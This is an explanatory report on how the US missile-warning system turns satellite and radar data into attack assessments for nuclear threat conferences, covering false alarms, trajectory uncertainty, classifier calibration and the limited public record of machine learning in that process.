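# Automated attack characterization and nuclear threat assessment conferences

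## What attack assessment is and who judges it

Attack assessment is the judgment of whether a reported missile attack is real, how large it is and what its targets are. In the United States, duty officers and commanders make this judgment within minutes, using satellite and radar data that computers have already sorted, and pass it up through a series of emergency telephone conferences. These range from routine calls among officers on watch to a conference with the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

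Each part of the judgment affects a different choice. A nuclear reply to a false alarm would itself start a war, but if the officers dismiss a real attack, the president may lose bombers, command posts and the chance to reach safety. The size of the attack matters because a single missile could be an accident or a test gone wrong, so a president can wait to see where it lands. Several hundred missiles can hardly be an accident, and they could destroy much of the US force on the ground. The likely targets show what could be lost by waiting. Warheads headed for missile silos threaten weapons that cannot be moved in time, and warheads headed for Washington threaten the president and the staff who would pass on any order.

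### The official terms

Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little consensus in the US intelligence community on how to define warning. The terms in use include strategic, tactical, political and incident warning. The distinction that matters in missile warning is between tactical warning, which is notice that an enemy has launched an attack, and strategic warning, which is notice that an attack may be coming.

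Official usage blurs even that distinction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines the redacted text of a 2011 instruction from U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation). The instruction defines strategic warning as a notification that hostilities "may be imminent", which might arrive minutes, hours, days or longer before they begin. Herb Lin, one of Hayes's reviewers, objected that "imminent" could describe either warning of missiles already in flight, on a scale of minutes, or warning from intelligence that an attack is likely, on a scale of at least hours or days.

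The Department of Defense's *JP 1-02* (2016), then the military's official glossary, defines attack assessment as weighing what is known to establish the "nature and objectives" of an actual or possible attack, so that leaders can decide in time. Establishing the objectives takes more than sensor measurements. A radar can track an object and a computer can work out where it will land, but somebody has to infer what the attacker hopes to achieve by landing it there.

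Attack characterization is the part of the assessment that describes the number and type of weapons, the launch points and the likely targets. Machines already do much of this work.

The United States and Canada produce both the warning and the assessment with a system of sensors, computers, links and command posts called integrated tactical warning and attack assessment, or ITW/AA. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, STRATCOM lists the system's users as the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Canadian government, a British space operations centre and the senior US regional commanders, among others. They need the information for awareness of the situation and for "force survival, force employment, and reconstitution". The same information therefore supports both force survival, a modest precaution that gets aircraft and commanders out of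 harm's way, and force employment, the irrevocable use of the weapons.

STRATCOM requires the information to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that the last requirement is realistic because real information usually arrives degraded, and he says designs that assume otherwise are often misleading "if not delusional". The requirement still reflects a policy choice. For short-range missiles fired at troops overseas, commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which means they want reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones. Warning of an attack on North America must meet a stricter standard because the reaction to a false report could be much worse.

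### Sensors, computers and command posts

The fullest public description of the system is more than four decades old. Two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated false alarms that occurred in June 1980, and the unclassified version of their findings, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the system's parts. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the locations and some of the procedure. ICBM stands for intercontinental ballistic missile and SLBM for submarine-launched ballistic missile.

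| Sensor | Location | Main warning task | Command posts receiving its data directly in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Orbit | Detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, shortly after launch | All four |
| Pave Paws radars | Cape Cod, Massachusetts; Beale, California | Detect SLBMs off the east and west coasts | All four |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars | Thule, Greenland; Clear, Alaska; Fylingdales, England | Detect ICBMs on northern routes | NORAD |
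| Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System | Cavalier, North Dakota | Track ICBMs late in flight and help describe the attack | NORAD |
| Two older radars | Florida | Detect SLBMs from the south | NORAD |
| Cobra Dane radar | Shemya, Alaska | Give early warning of ICBMs; observe Soviet missile tests | NORAD |

Much of this network was still in service in 2011. The STRATCOM instruction lists radars at Clear, Cape Cod, Thule, Beale, Fylingdales and Cavalier, several of which had upgraded equipment and were also used for missile defence. The newer Space-Based Infrared System satellites had joined the older ones, and separate space sensors reported nuclear detonations.

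Sensor data passes through computers before it reaches the people who judge it. Some of these computers are beside the radars, and others are at the ground stations that receive satellite signals. By 2011 the main satellite station was at Buckley in Colorado, where operators and software combined the data into event reports for the command posts. The next section explains how the software gets from a signal to a count of missiles.

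In 1980 four command posts evaluated the results:

- The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, had the job of saying whether North America was under attack. The United States and Canada set it up as a joint command in 1958, according to *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, and its deputy commander in 2015 was a Canadian general.
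- The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon served the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Five teams took turns on watch there.
- The Alternate National Military Command Center, at Fort Ritchie in Maryland, stood 130 kilometres away in case the Pentagon was lost.
- Strategic Air Command, at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. STRATCOM now has its headquarters on the same base.

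For an attack by submarine missiles, duty officers at the Pentagon and at Offutt could compare two displays, one that drew directly on the sensors and one that carried NORAD's analysis of the same data. For other radar data, they had only NORAD's analysis. They could check the automated result themselves only when a circuit brought the sensor data directly into their room.

The system's main protection against error is dual phenomenology, which means checking a detection with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. A satellite detects infrared radiation from a rocket motor, and a radar tracks the missile some minutes later. Sunlight, fires or other natural events can produce a similar infrared signature, but they do not put a solid object on a missile's path, so the two sensors are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Hart and Goldwater called the method a long-standing,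 fundamental design feature, and STRATCOM still defined its warning coverage by it in 2011.

Verification by a second source has limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, no significant action followed a satellite detection until another source verified it, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence", so a large enough signal from the satellites alone might have sufficed. Sensor coverage also has gaps. Under the 2011 instruction, operators could rate a sensor system green when it covered three quarters of the area from which a threat might come. Because the check works on what the sensors detect, it doesn't protect against a fault in the computers and links further along unless someone checks the sensors directly.

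### The three conferences

The four command posts began conferring by telephone when data suggested a threat or when nobody could tell what the data meant. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference, each more senior than the last.

The missile display conference is the lowest level of conference. The Pentagon's command center started it, and duty officers there and at the NORAD and Strategic Air Command posts took part. They had to establish only whether a detection posed a threat to North America. NORAD's Command Director, the officer in charge of the watch, contacted the sensor sites and told the others the answer. Hart and Goldwater, however, write that the conference ended when NORAD's commander-in-chief, a more senior officer, judged that the available data showed either a threat or none. The Command Director may have spoken for him in routine cases, which were nearly all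 cases.

This conference did not itself trigger protective measures, but some measures could begin without one. Until the summer of 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The crews would run to their aircraft and start the engines. After the June false alarms, his superiors changed the rule to require him, under most conditions, to first compare the data direct from the sensors with the data from NORAD.

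If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed, bringing in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They had to determine the nature of the threat and direct the first steps to help US forces survive it. In November 1979, the Deputy Director for Operations at the Pentagon's command center called the conference, according to a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded that memorandum to the president's national security adviser.

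At this level, the procedure included protective action. The Pacific Command's airborne command post, an aircraft from which officers could direct forces if their headquarters were destroyed, routinely prepared to take off. In the 1979 incident, air defence fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft also took off. Calling the conference could trigger these measures even if the caller believed there was no threat. In June 1980, a duty officer convened one mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and the Pacific aircraft still took off.

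The missile attack conference is the highest level. According to Hart and Goldwater, it would meet if the threat persisted and would bring in all senior personnel, including the president. None had met by October 1980. Brown's memorandum gives the levels in the same order, with the "National Command Authorities" (the president and the secretary of defense) joining only at the highest. Neither account lists the measures the conference would set off, but its purpose is clear enough from its membership, which includes the people who can decide on a nuclear response.

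Later documents confirm part of this picture. In the 2011 instruction, STRATCOM assigns staff in NORAD's command center to determine an attack's characteristics and to take part in "National Event and National Threat conferences". These names would suit the two lower levels, but Hayes quotes no passage that matches the new names to the old ones. The instruction may also be out of date. It is not public who joins each conference today, what finding leads from one level to the next, or which forces then move. The 1980 account is good evidence of how the Americans designed the procedure, but weaker evidence of how they run it now.

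The division of responsibility is better documented. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command that assessed an attack should also respond to it. They found no one who objected to separating the two tasks, on the grounds that each involves different considerations and both would have to be done at a moment of extreme tension. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally and called the conclusion intuitive. Later rules allow an exception. STRATCOM's commander, who also commands the nuclear forces, makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot. The two headquarters also share work in ordinary times. U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM hosts ITWAA Stakeholders Conference* (2015) describes strategic warning as a mission that STRATCOM and NORAD carry out together.

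### The time available

An ICBM fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. An SLBM would have taken less time because a submarine could fire from closer range. The unclassified edition of Hart and Goldwater's report does not include a flight time for SLBMs.

The president has only part of the missiles' flight time in which to decide. The satellites need a short while to register the launch. Pave Paws would detect submarine missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would detect ICBMs several minutes after that, so some of the flight time has passed before the second source that dual phenomenology requires is available. Then the duty officers have to confer, the commander has to reach a judgment, and someone has to bring the president into the conference and explain the situation. After the decision, there must still be time for a launch order to reach the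 crews and for the missiles to leave their silos before the warheads arrive.

In November 1979, officers took just under six minutes from the first alarm to formally determine that it was false. That is a fifth of an ICBM's flight time. The case was an easy one because the satellites and radars were working normally and did not confirm the alarm.

Submarine missiles also make the problem worse because they could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts before the ICBMs landed. The United States would then depend on whatever had survived, chiefly aircraft already in the air. Hart and Goldwater concluded that it was very important to use the short period before that happened. The best information and the most working equipment are available early, when the fewest senior people have joined the conference.

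### Launch under attack

Launch under attack is the option of firing land-based missiles after warning of an incoming enemy strike but before its warheads destroy the missiles. Many writers also call this "launch on warning". Others reserve that term for a launch based only on the first indications of a strike, and use "launch under attack" only for one made after several sensors have confirmed the strike.

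The argument for having the option is that an enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who waits for the first explosions may have fewer missiles left to use. But nobody can call back a missile launched in error. Bombers can be called back, and Hart and Goldwater could defend sending crews to their aircraft as prudent because senior leaders would still have many decisions to make between starting an engine and attacking a target.

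Attack assessment matters mainly because a president may want to launch under attack, which means acting on the assessment itself. A president who intends to absorb the first strike can wait for reports of detonations and needs the assessment mainly to protect people and aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes that the time to decide on a launch under attack may shrink to minutes, whereas leaders in other scenarios might have days or weeks.

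### What a machine's assessment might change

People have so far judged the computer's output before it reached the conferences. Brown assured Carter in 1979 that the design placed human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes", and Hart and Goldwater wrote a year later that trained personnel evaluated the data at every step. These personnel also recorded how certain they were. A Pave Paws operator, for instance, passed on the radar's report along with his or her confidence in it. At the top of the warning chain, the warning commander makes a confidence statement, a formal declaration of how sure he is that an attack is under way.

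Machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, could take over more of this work. It might combine data from several sensors into a single result, called a fused assessment, perhaps with a probability attached. That would save minutes, but the first description of the event would then come from software, and everyone who joined the conference later would hear that description before the evidence, or instead of it.

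Three ideas from the study of judgment help in thinking about the consequences. Framing is the way the first presentation of a question or finding affects what people later conclude. Officers who hear "forty missiles, bound for the silos" start with different assumptions than officers who hear that a satellite has detected unexplained heat. Ratification is the approval of a conclusion without an independent check that could have changed it. From outside, it can look just like a careful review, because the same people are on the line and use the same wording. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Shanahan expects this bias to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, and he warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how artificial intelligence shaped the analysis behind a recommendation.

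Would a machine's assessment settle the conclusion before senior participants join, so that they merely ratify it in the later conferences? Would the staff still have enough time and evidence of their own to challenge it?

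## How sensor data become a count, a target area and a confidence statement

Staff can challenge an assessment only with the evidence they receive, and most of the original evidence never reaches them. A warning satellite takes millions of readings a day, but the officers on watch at the Pentagon receive a message with little more than a number of missiles, a time and a place. Software does most of the processing that turns the readings into that message, before any conference begins.

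The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses divides this work into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction of flight to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the results to command posts by computer link or by voice. For example, an ICBM fired from Russia at the central United States would involve all three roles.

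### From heat to a reported launch

The first detection would come from an infrared satellite. AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a military teaching text, describes the older generation, the Defense Support Program satellites. Each satellite orbits about 35,000 kilometres above the equator and spins once every ten seconds. Its telescope points slightly off the axis of spin, so each turn sweeps an array of more than 6,000 infrared detector cells across the visible half of the Earth. A cell that passes over a hot source produces a signal proportional to the source's intensity. Onboard electronics amplify the signal, digitize it and transmit it to the ground.

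No person takes part in this stage. The data sent down give only brightness and direction, measured every ten seconds. They include no picture of the missile, no measurement of its distance and no record of what it did between sweeps.

At the ground station, computers extract the readings that look like launches or nuclear explosions and discard the rest. They then produce an event message, "either automatically or via operator intervention". A crew evaluates all the mission data and releases them, so a person decides whether a report leaves the station. However, the crew considers only the events that the software has already selected.

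According to Hart and Goldwater, as part of that selection the system compares the infrared signature of a new event with signatures it has previously recorded from Soviet missiles. A rocket's signature is mainly the way its brightness changes as it burns. Different missiles burn for different lengths of time, and the brightness drops and recovers when one stage falls away and the next ignites. A good match indicates that the event is a missile and which type it is, and analysts can infer its range and normal acceleration from the type. The military has not published the matching rules. Anyone who receives only the software's label, such as the name of a missile type, cannot tell how close the match was or what the next-best match was.

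### The detection threshold

Besides sunlight and fires, the satellites detect jet afterburners, as Hayes mentions. They also detect heat from geological activity, which civilian agencies study with the same data, according to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the units that run the sensors. The software therefore needs a threshold below which it treats a signal as background. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from glare and noise but causes the system to miss more launches of faint rockets.

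An invented example shows how much a small change in the threshold can affect both false alarms and missed rockets. If each of 6,000 cells takes one reading per turn, a satellite collects about 52 million readings a day. Suppose random noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and a faint rocket adds six units to the signal. With the threshold at 4.75 units, noise alone crosses it about 50 times a day, and the system misses the rocket on 11 per cent of sweeps. Raising the threshold to 5.6 units cuts the false crossings to about one every two days but increases the misses to 34 per cent of sweeps.

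Engineers can improve on these numbers by requiring a signal on two successive sweeps, since random noise seldom crosses the threshold twice in a row in the same place. This adds a ten-second delay and does little about sunlight glinting off a cloud, because the glint may still be there on the next sweep.

STRATCOM says the relation between performance and false reports is adjustable, but that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". People set the threshold in advance, and the software applies it to each event. Hart and Goldwater described finding the right balance as a continuing problem. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, about four a day, some of them only because a change to a sensor might produce odd data. They held another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences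 and 69 to evaluate possible threats, and none of the events in either period was an attack.

The rules for operators also affect the balance between false reports and missed missiles. In theatre warning, which covers missiles fired at forces overseas, STRATCOM requires a unit that releases a false report to cancel it immediately. But it counts failure to report a real missile that meets the criteria as a "mission failure", so an operator in doubt has good reason to send the report. In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against accidents, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one.

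### Predicting the impact area

Two satellites that observe the same plume from different positions can locate the missile by triangulation, whereas one satellite gives only its direction. Software uses the missile's successive positions to estimate its launch point, heading and speed. The launch point is the easiest to estimate because the missile starts on the ground and the satellite detects it soon after launch.

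The impact point is much harder to estimate. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its position, speed and direction at burnout, when its motor stops, largely determine where it will land. Before burnout the missile is still accelerating, and nobody outside the attacker's forces knows when the motor will stop, so the software can project only a range of possible impact points. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives the official name for this range, the threat fan. In March 1980, a Soviet training launch led to a threat assessment conference because a threat fan reached into the United States.

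The fan is wide because the distance a missile travels depends very strongly on its speed. Let Q be the square of the ratio between the missile's burnout speed and the speed of a satellite in a circular orbit at the same height. Let Ψ be the range angle, which is the angle at the Earth's centre between the burnout point and the impact point. For the greatest range that a missile can reach at a given speed,

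sin(Ψ/2) = Q / (2 − Q)

A flight from a Russian silo to an American one could plausibly cover 8,000 kilometres. Dividing that distance by the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres gives a range angle of 1.26 radians, or 72 degrees. The sine of half that angle is 0.587, so Q is 0.740. The missile's burnout speed is then 86 per cent of orbital speed, or about 6.8 kilometres per second.

Differentiating the formula gives the effect of a small error in the speed, v:

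ΔΨ = [8Q / ((2 − Q)² cos(Ψ/2))] × (Δv/v)

For this flight the expression in square brackets is about 4.6, so a speed error of 1 per cent, or 68 metres per second, changes the range angle by 0.046 radians. Multiplying that angle by the Earth's radius gives a shift in the impact point of about 290 kilometres. A heading error moves the impact point sideways by a little over 100 kilometres per degree.

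Speed errors of this size are easy to make. Late in its burn an ICBM may accelerate at six times the force of gravity, which would add 68 metres per second in little more than a second. A Defense Support Program satellite sweeps the missile once every ten. The software has to fill the gap from what it has stored about the way that type of missile usually flies, so a wrong signature match also produces a wrong impact point. The attacker can also stop the motor early to hit a nearer target. (Some of the newer satellites carry a second sensor that operators can direct at a chosen area, which should help, but it can't reveal a burnout that has yet to happen.)

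The formula also assumes the most efficient launch angle. A missile launched at a higher or lower angle lands short of its maximum range, so an estimate of speed alone gives only the far edge of the fan.

A 1 per cent error in a missile's estimated speed is enough to confuse an attack on a field of missile silos with an attack on a city. Denver is about 160 kilometres from Cheyenne, Wyoming, where one of the three US silo forces has its base, and such an error can move the predicted impact point by well over that distance. To place the impact within 30 kilometres, the software would have to estimate the speed to within about 0.1 per cent, or 7 metres per second, and the heading to within a fraction of a degree. Without that precision, a report that the missile is bound for the silos relies partly on an assumption about what the attacker would want to hit.

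The same uncertainty affects whether an event counts as a threat. STRATCOM's definition of a missile threat includes any missile that could threaten North America or the area within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of its coast, and that margin is narrower than the error in the example.

A large attack would be easier to assess in one respect, because random errors in separate tracks are unlikely to make 200 predicted impact points cluster around the three silo fields. But if the software uses the wrong flight profile for that type of missile, the error will shift all 200 points in the same direction. Many ICBMs also carry several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them towards different targets after the main motors burn out, so even a perfect measurement at burnout would not show where each warhead will land.

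According to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, leaders are supposed to learn the "size and intent" of an attack from the warning system. In the first minutes, people would have to infer intent largely from predicted impact points that may be wrong by hundreds of kilometres.

### Radar confirmation and the count

Several minutes later, the missile comes within range of a ground radar. By then its motor has stopped, and the radar measures the coasting missile's distance and direction many times, improving the estimate of its path with each measurement. On an 8,000-kilometre flight, an error of one metre per second in the estimated speed moves the predicted impact point by about four kilometres. A good radar track can therefore show whether the missile is heading for a silo field or a city when a satellite track could not, but it isn't available until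 later in the flight.

Computers also do most of this work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Pave Paws report in 1985 included the type of object, its launch time, the time and predicted location of impact, and which radar had detected it. The operator judged the finished report but did not calculate the track. Cobra Dane's computers checked whether a new detection correlated with other data and, if the object was a missile, calculated where it would land.

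The radar also contributes to the count. A satellite counts burning motors, and therefore missiles, whereas a radar's count may include warheads, decoys and empty rocket stages. To produce a count, the software must determine which detections belong to the same missile. Two missiles launched close together may appear as one track, and one missile may appear as two. In theatre warning, STRATCOM calls the second error a "double release", meaning that one unit reports a single missile under two track numbers. In 1985 the Air Force was planning to increase the power of the Pave Paws radars, partly to improve their counts.

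An officer might check the grouping of two or three tracks by eye, but with 200 tracks he would have to accept the computer's total. That total alone would not show how many groupings were doubtful.

### The message to the command posts

At NORAD, computers combined the incoming reports and staff reviewed the results. Under the 2011 instruction, the command center's staff also correlate the event with other information and make a recommendation to NORAD's commander, who validates the event.

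The other command posts receive less information than NORAD does. In 1980, the message NORAD sent them had fields for the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs launched. A command post cannot tell from these numbers how bright the signal was, how well it matched a stored signature or which sensor had doubtful readings. Without a direct circuit to the sensors, it would have to ask NORAD.

Even sending the message takes several steps, and a fault in any of them can add missiles that no sensor detected. In testimony published in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, described the device that caused the false alarms of June 1980. The device took results from NORAD's main computer, formatted them for transmission and added information that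 the receiving posts needed to interpret them. Although the sensors and the main computer worked without error, a faulty circuit in the device generated false warning data and added them to the message.

The receiving computers could also change the result. GAO's *National Defense* (1985), a summary of later testimony, reports that the computers at NORAD and at other commands did not process data identically. Two posts could therefore reach different results from the same input. Such a disagreement would be a nuisance in an emergency, but it would at least warn officers that one of the results came from the processing rather than from what the sensors detected.

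### Valid data and a real attack

Officers who evaluate a warning have to answer two questions that are easily confused. The first, sensor validity, is whether the equipment was working and detected a real object or event. The second, attack validity, is whether the data mean that an enemy is attacking North America.

Sensor data can be valid even when there is no attack. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The radar had detected a real object, a rocket body close to the end of its orbit, but the system misidentified it. During a foreign missile test, the system can even identify the missile correctly although there is no attack.

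Proving a report false does not rule out an attack either, because it shows only that something is wrong with the equipment. Hart and Goldwater noticed that officers at the command posts remained confused for a while after realising that the warnings of June 1980 were false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

Different people judge whether the sensor data are valid and whether there is an attack. Operators at the sensor sites can vouch for their equipment and detections. Space Operations Command makes its main satellite unit responsible for validating missile warning data and passing them on so that others can determine whether there is an attack. It also states that the satellites' warning outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

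NORAD's commander decides whether there is an attack and combines the count and the target area in his confidence statement. GAO recorded in 1981 that NORAD sent the national leadership and Strategic Air Command both warning messages and its own "confidence assessments".

Probability theory gives a compact way to describe the commander's task, though nobody should imagine him doing the arithmetic:

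odds of an attack after the reports = odds before the reports × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely these reports would be during an attack than without one. It depends on sensor validity, because a radar with a known fault could easily produce such reports without an attack. It also depends on the pattern, since a single missile on an odd heading is weaker evidence than hundreds launched together. The prior odds of an attack come from outside the sensor system, from intelligence and the state of relations with the other country.

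The commander then summarizes all of this in one short statement, which leaves out the reasons for his doubt. Medium confidence might mean that the sensor data are excellent but an attack makes no political sense, or that the data are poor but the country is in a crisis. Senior officers might want to seek an explanation from the other government in the first case and check the radars in the second, but they can tell the cases apart only if someone on the line explains the commander's doubt.

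STRATCOM requires an assessment of every nuclear detonation, even if earlier missile events or detonations "were assessed as YES".

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

The public documents describe processing that relies on thresholds set by engineers and signatures recorded from earlier launches. A learned classifier could do the same tasks. Its developers collect examples with known answers, such as plumes labelled by missile type and glints labelled as harmless. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, until its outputs match most of the labels, without anyone writing down the resulting rule.

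| | Fixed rules and signature matching | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Pass or fail on each test, and the closest missile type | A score for each label, such as 0.93 for "ICBM launch" |
| What an officer can inspect | The measurement, the threshold, and the new signature beside the stored one | The input data, the score, and the record of similar scores on past events |
| A missile nobody has recorded before | May match nothing, which tells the officer that something is unusual | May receive a familiar label with a high score |
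| Correcting an error | Engineers change a threshold or add a signature | Developers retrain it, and its results on other events may change too |

Signature matching and learned models differ only in degree. Both depend on records of past launches, and both can produce a score. A simple learned model with few inputs may be easier to follow than a long list of rules. The differences are greatest for large neural networks, which can find patterns that no engineer would think to specify, but whose internal numbers an officer cannot interpret.

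A classifier's score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that scores match how often the classifier is right. For example, about nine in ten of the events scoring 0.9 should be labeled correctly. Training alone does not guarantee this, so developers have to compare the scores with the outcomes of events kept out of the training data and correct the scores if necessary.

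A classifier that identifies launches or short-range missiles would soon build up a record that others could check. Hayes cites an estimate of six to 20 missiles detected during an uneventful shift at the Buckley satellite station, and hundreds may fly in a single day during a war. Analysts can later establish what most of these were and where they landed.

A score for "this is an attack on North America" would have no such record, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack on North America. Developers would have to train the classifier on simulations, and the score would depend on how many attacks they chose to simulate. If half of the training examples are attacks and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them, a score of 0.9 means that data like these are nine times as likely in a simulated attack as in a harmless event. But if only one event in 10,000 is an attack in real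 use, the same data imply odds of 9 to 9,999. That is a probability of about 0.09 per cent, about a thousandth of the 90 per cent that an officer might infer from the score.

Nobody knows the true proportion of attacks, and it would change with the political situation. A classifier can therefore give a tested probability for sensor validity or missile type, but not for attack validity. Someone still has to supply the prior odds of an attack, either the commander at the time or a developer who decided years earlier how many attacks to simulate.

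An officer who doubts a signature match can put the two curves side by side and point to where they differ, and a colleague at another command post can look at the same place. If he doubts a classifier's score of 0.93, he can ask how often such scores have been right and whether the other sensors agree. Some software will highlight the readings that influenced a score most, but the highlighting is itself an estimate of how the classifier works, and the officer would need time to interpret it. His task would be easier if the classifier scored each sensor separately, because he could not tell from a single fused score whether the radar had confirmed the satellite's detection or had detected nothing.

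## What is publicly known about machine learning in missile warning

The public information on machine learning in missile warning consists of one contractor's project to remove false missile tracks, a September 2026 Pentagon request for software that turns sensor data into scored alerts, and speeches in which commanders call for more artificial intelligence (AI), mostly without saying where in the warning process they would use it. It is not publicly known whether a learned classifier already helps to assess missile attacks on the United States. None of the machine-learning projects described below has a publicly confirmed role in counting an attacker's missiles, predicting their targets or supporting the commander's confidence statement.

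### Older automation and machine learning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls existing warning systems "semi-automated" because they detect and track possible launches but rely on operators to interpret the results. This term is more precise than "AI", which commentators often use for any software in the warning system, including software that has run there for decades. The ground computers and signature matching described in the previous section are semi-automated in this sense, and they follow rules that engineers wrote.

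A function proposed for machine learning may be one that the warning system already performs. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, but Hart and Goldwater described the system doing this in 1980. A learned model might do it better, for instance when the signal is faint.

Fusion isn't new either. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* date from October 2025, when Correll was the nominee to lead STRATCOM. One question describes a computer system, the Combatant Commander's Integrated Command and Control System, that already "fuses the data" from the ground and space sensors. The committee does not explain how the system does this. It may apply written rules for deciding whether a radar track and a satellite track belong to the same missile, use a learned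 model, or do both.

The same uncertainty surrounds the new ground software for the infrared satellites, known as FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). *Acquiring Minds Episode 14* (Fountaine, Isler and Kane, 2026), a video for the Space Force's buying command, describes it as a programme that provides early missile warning and attack notifications to US forces and allies. According to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*, which relies on Firefly's account, a Space Force unit has used it with data from a wide-field satellite launched in 2022. FORGE's newness and its role in missile warning do not show that it uses machine learning.

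### Filtering and tracking

The clearest public example of machine learning in missile warning is a Northrop Grumman project. Agahi reports that in 2024 the company was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. It works at the identification and tracking steps, before any missile count reaches a command post. Agahi gives no figures for the false tracks it removed or the real missiles it rejected, and does not report that the Space Force put it into service.

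Those figures would matter. A working filter would spare duty officers some of the routine conferences, which they held about four times a day in 1979, but an officer at the Pentagon cannot question a track that the filter has already discarded.

New weapons make this kind of filter harder to build. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force*, Guillot (2026), the commander of NORAD, told senators in March 2026 about the weapons it now has to watch for. North Korea has paraded a larger ICBM, the Hwasong-20, but has not flight-tested it, so developers have no recorded flight to train a classifier on. China is working on fractional orbital weapons, which enter orbit and come down before completing one orbit. The ballistic formula in the previous section cannot predict where such a weapon will land, because that depends on where its operators make it brake. Russia intends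 its Sarmat missile to be able to approach from the south to avoid the older radars. On such an approach, the radar confirmation that dual phenomenology requires might come late or not at all.

Agahi also proposes using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings, so that operators can recognise a faulty sensor. This would help with sensor validity, discussed in the previous section. It would not have prevented the false alarms of June 1980, which began in the device that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. To detect that fault, a model would also have had to monitor the messages.

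The Space Force reportedly already uses an AI system for a related task, tracking objects in orbit. According to Defence Connect's *Saber Astronautics AI ‘Digital Guardian’ cuts space threat analysis*, an Australian company's platform called Windu automatically tracks these objects and predicts their movements, reducing an hour's analysis to seconds. This claim comes from the company itself. Better tracking could help missile warning indirectly. For example, an officer who knew that the rocket body detected from Mount Hebo in 1979 was due to fall could have dismissed the report sooner.

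### The September 2026 request

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, asked companies in September 2026 to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the request at length. DIU complained that current tools have trouble following new threats, updating their models of known ones, and telling apart objects that fly close together. The last weakness affects the count of missiles.

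DIU wanted software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. The software would look for relationships and "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss, and issue "confidence-scored alerts". DIU listed three ways of using the alerts. With an analyst in the loop, a person has to act before a result goes further. With a human on the loop, a person watches the process run and can stop it. In an automated workflow, nobody has to act on the results or watch the process. DIU asked for displays for operators and direct connections to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

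The request therefore covers nearly every step from detection to the summary that a commander sees. It also includes some technical limits:

- Results should appear no more than five seconds after the data arrive, and preferably within two.
- The software should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes.
- Companies should demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems in detecting, characterizing and attributing events.

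The normal data rate of thirty megabytes a minute is only four megabits a second, about what one stream of compressed high-definition video uses. Unless the bursts are frequent, most of the data would have to reach the software in reduced form, after other computers had applied their own thresholds. The software would lack any data those computers had discarded and would receive any data they had mislabelled.

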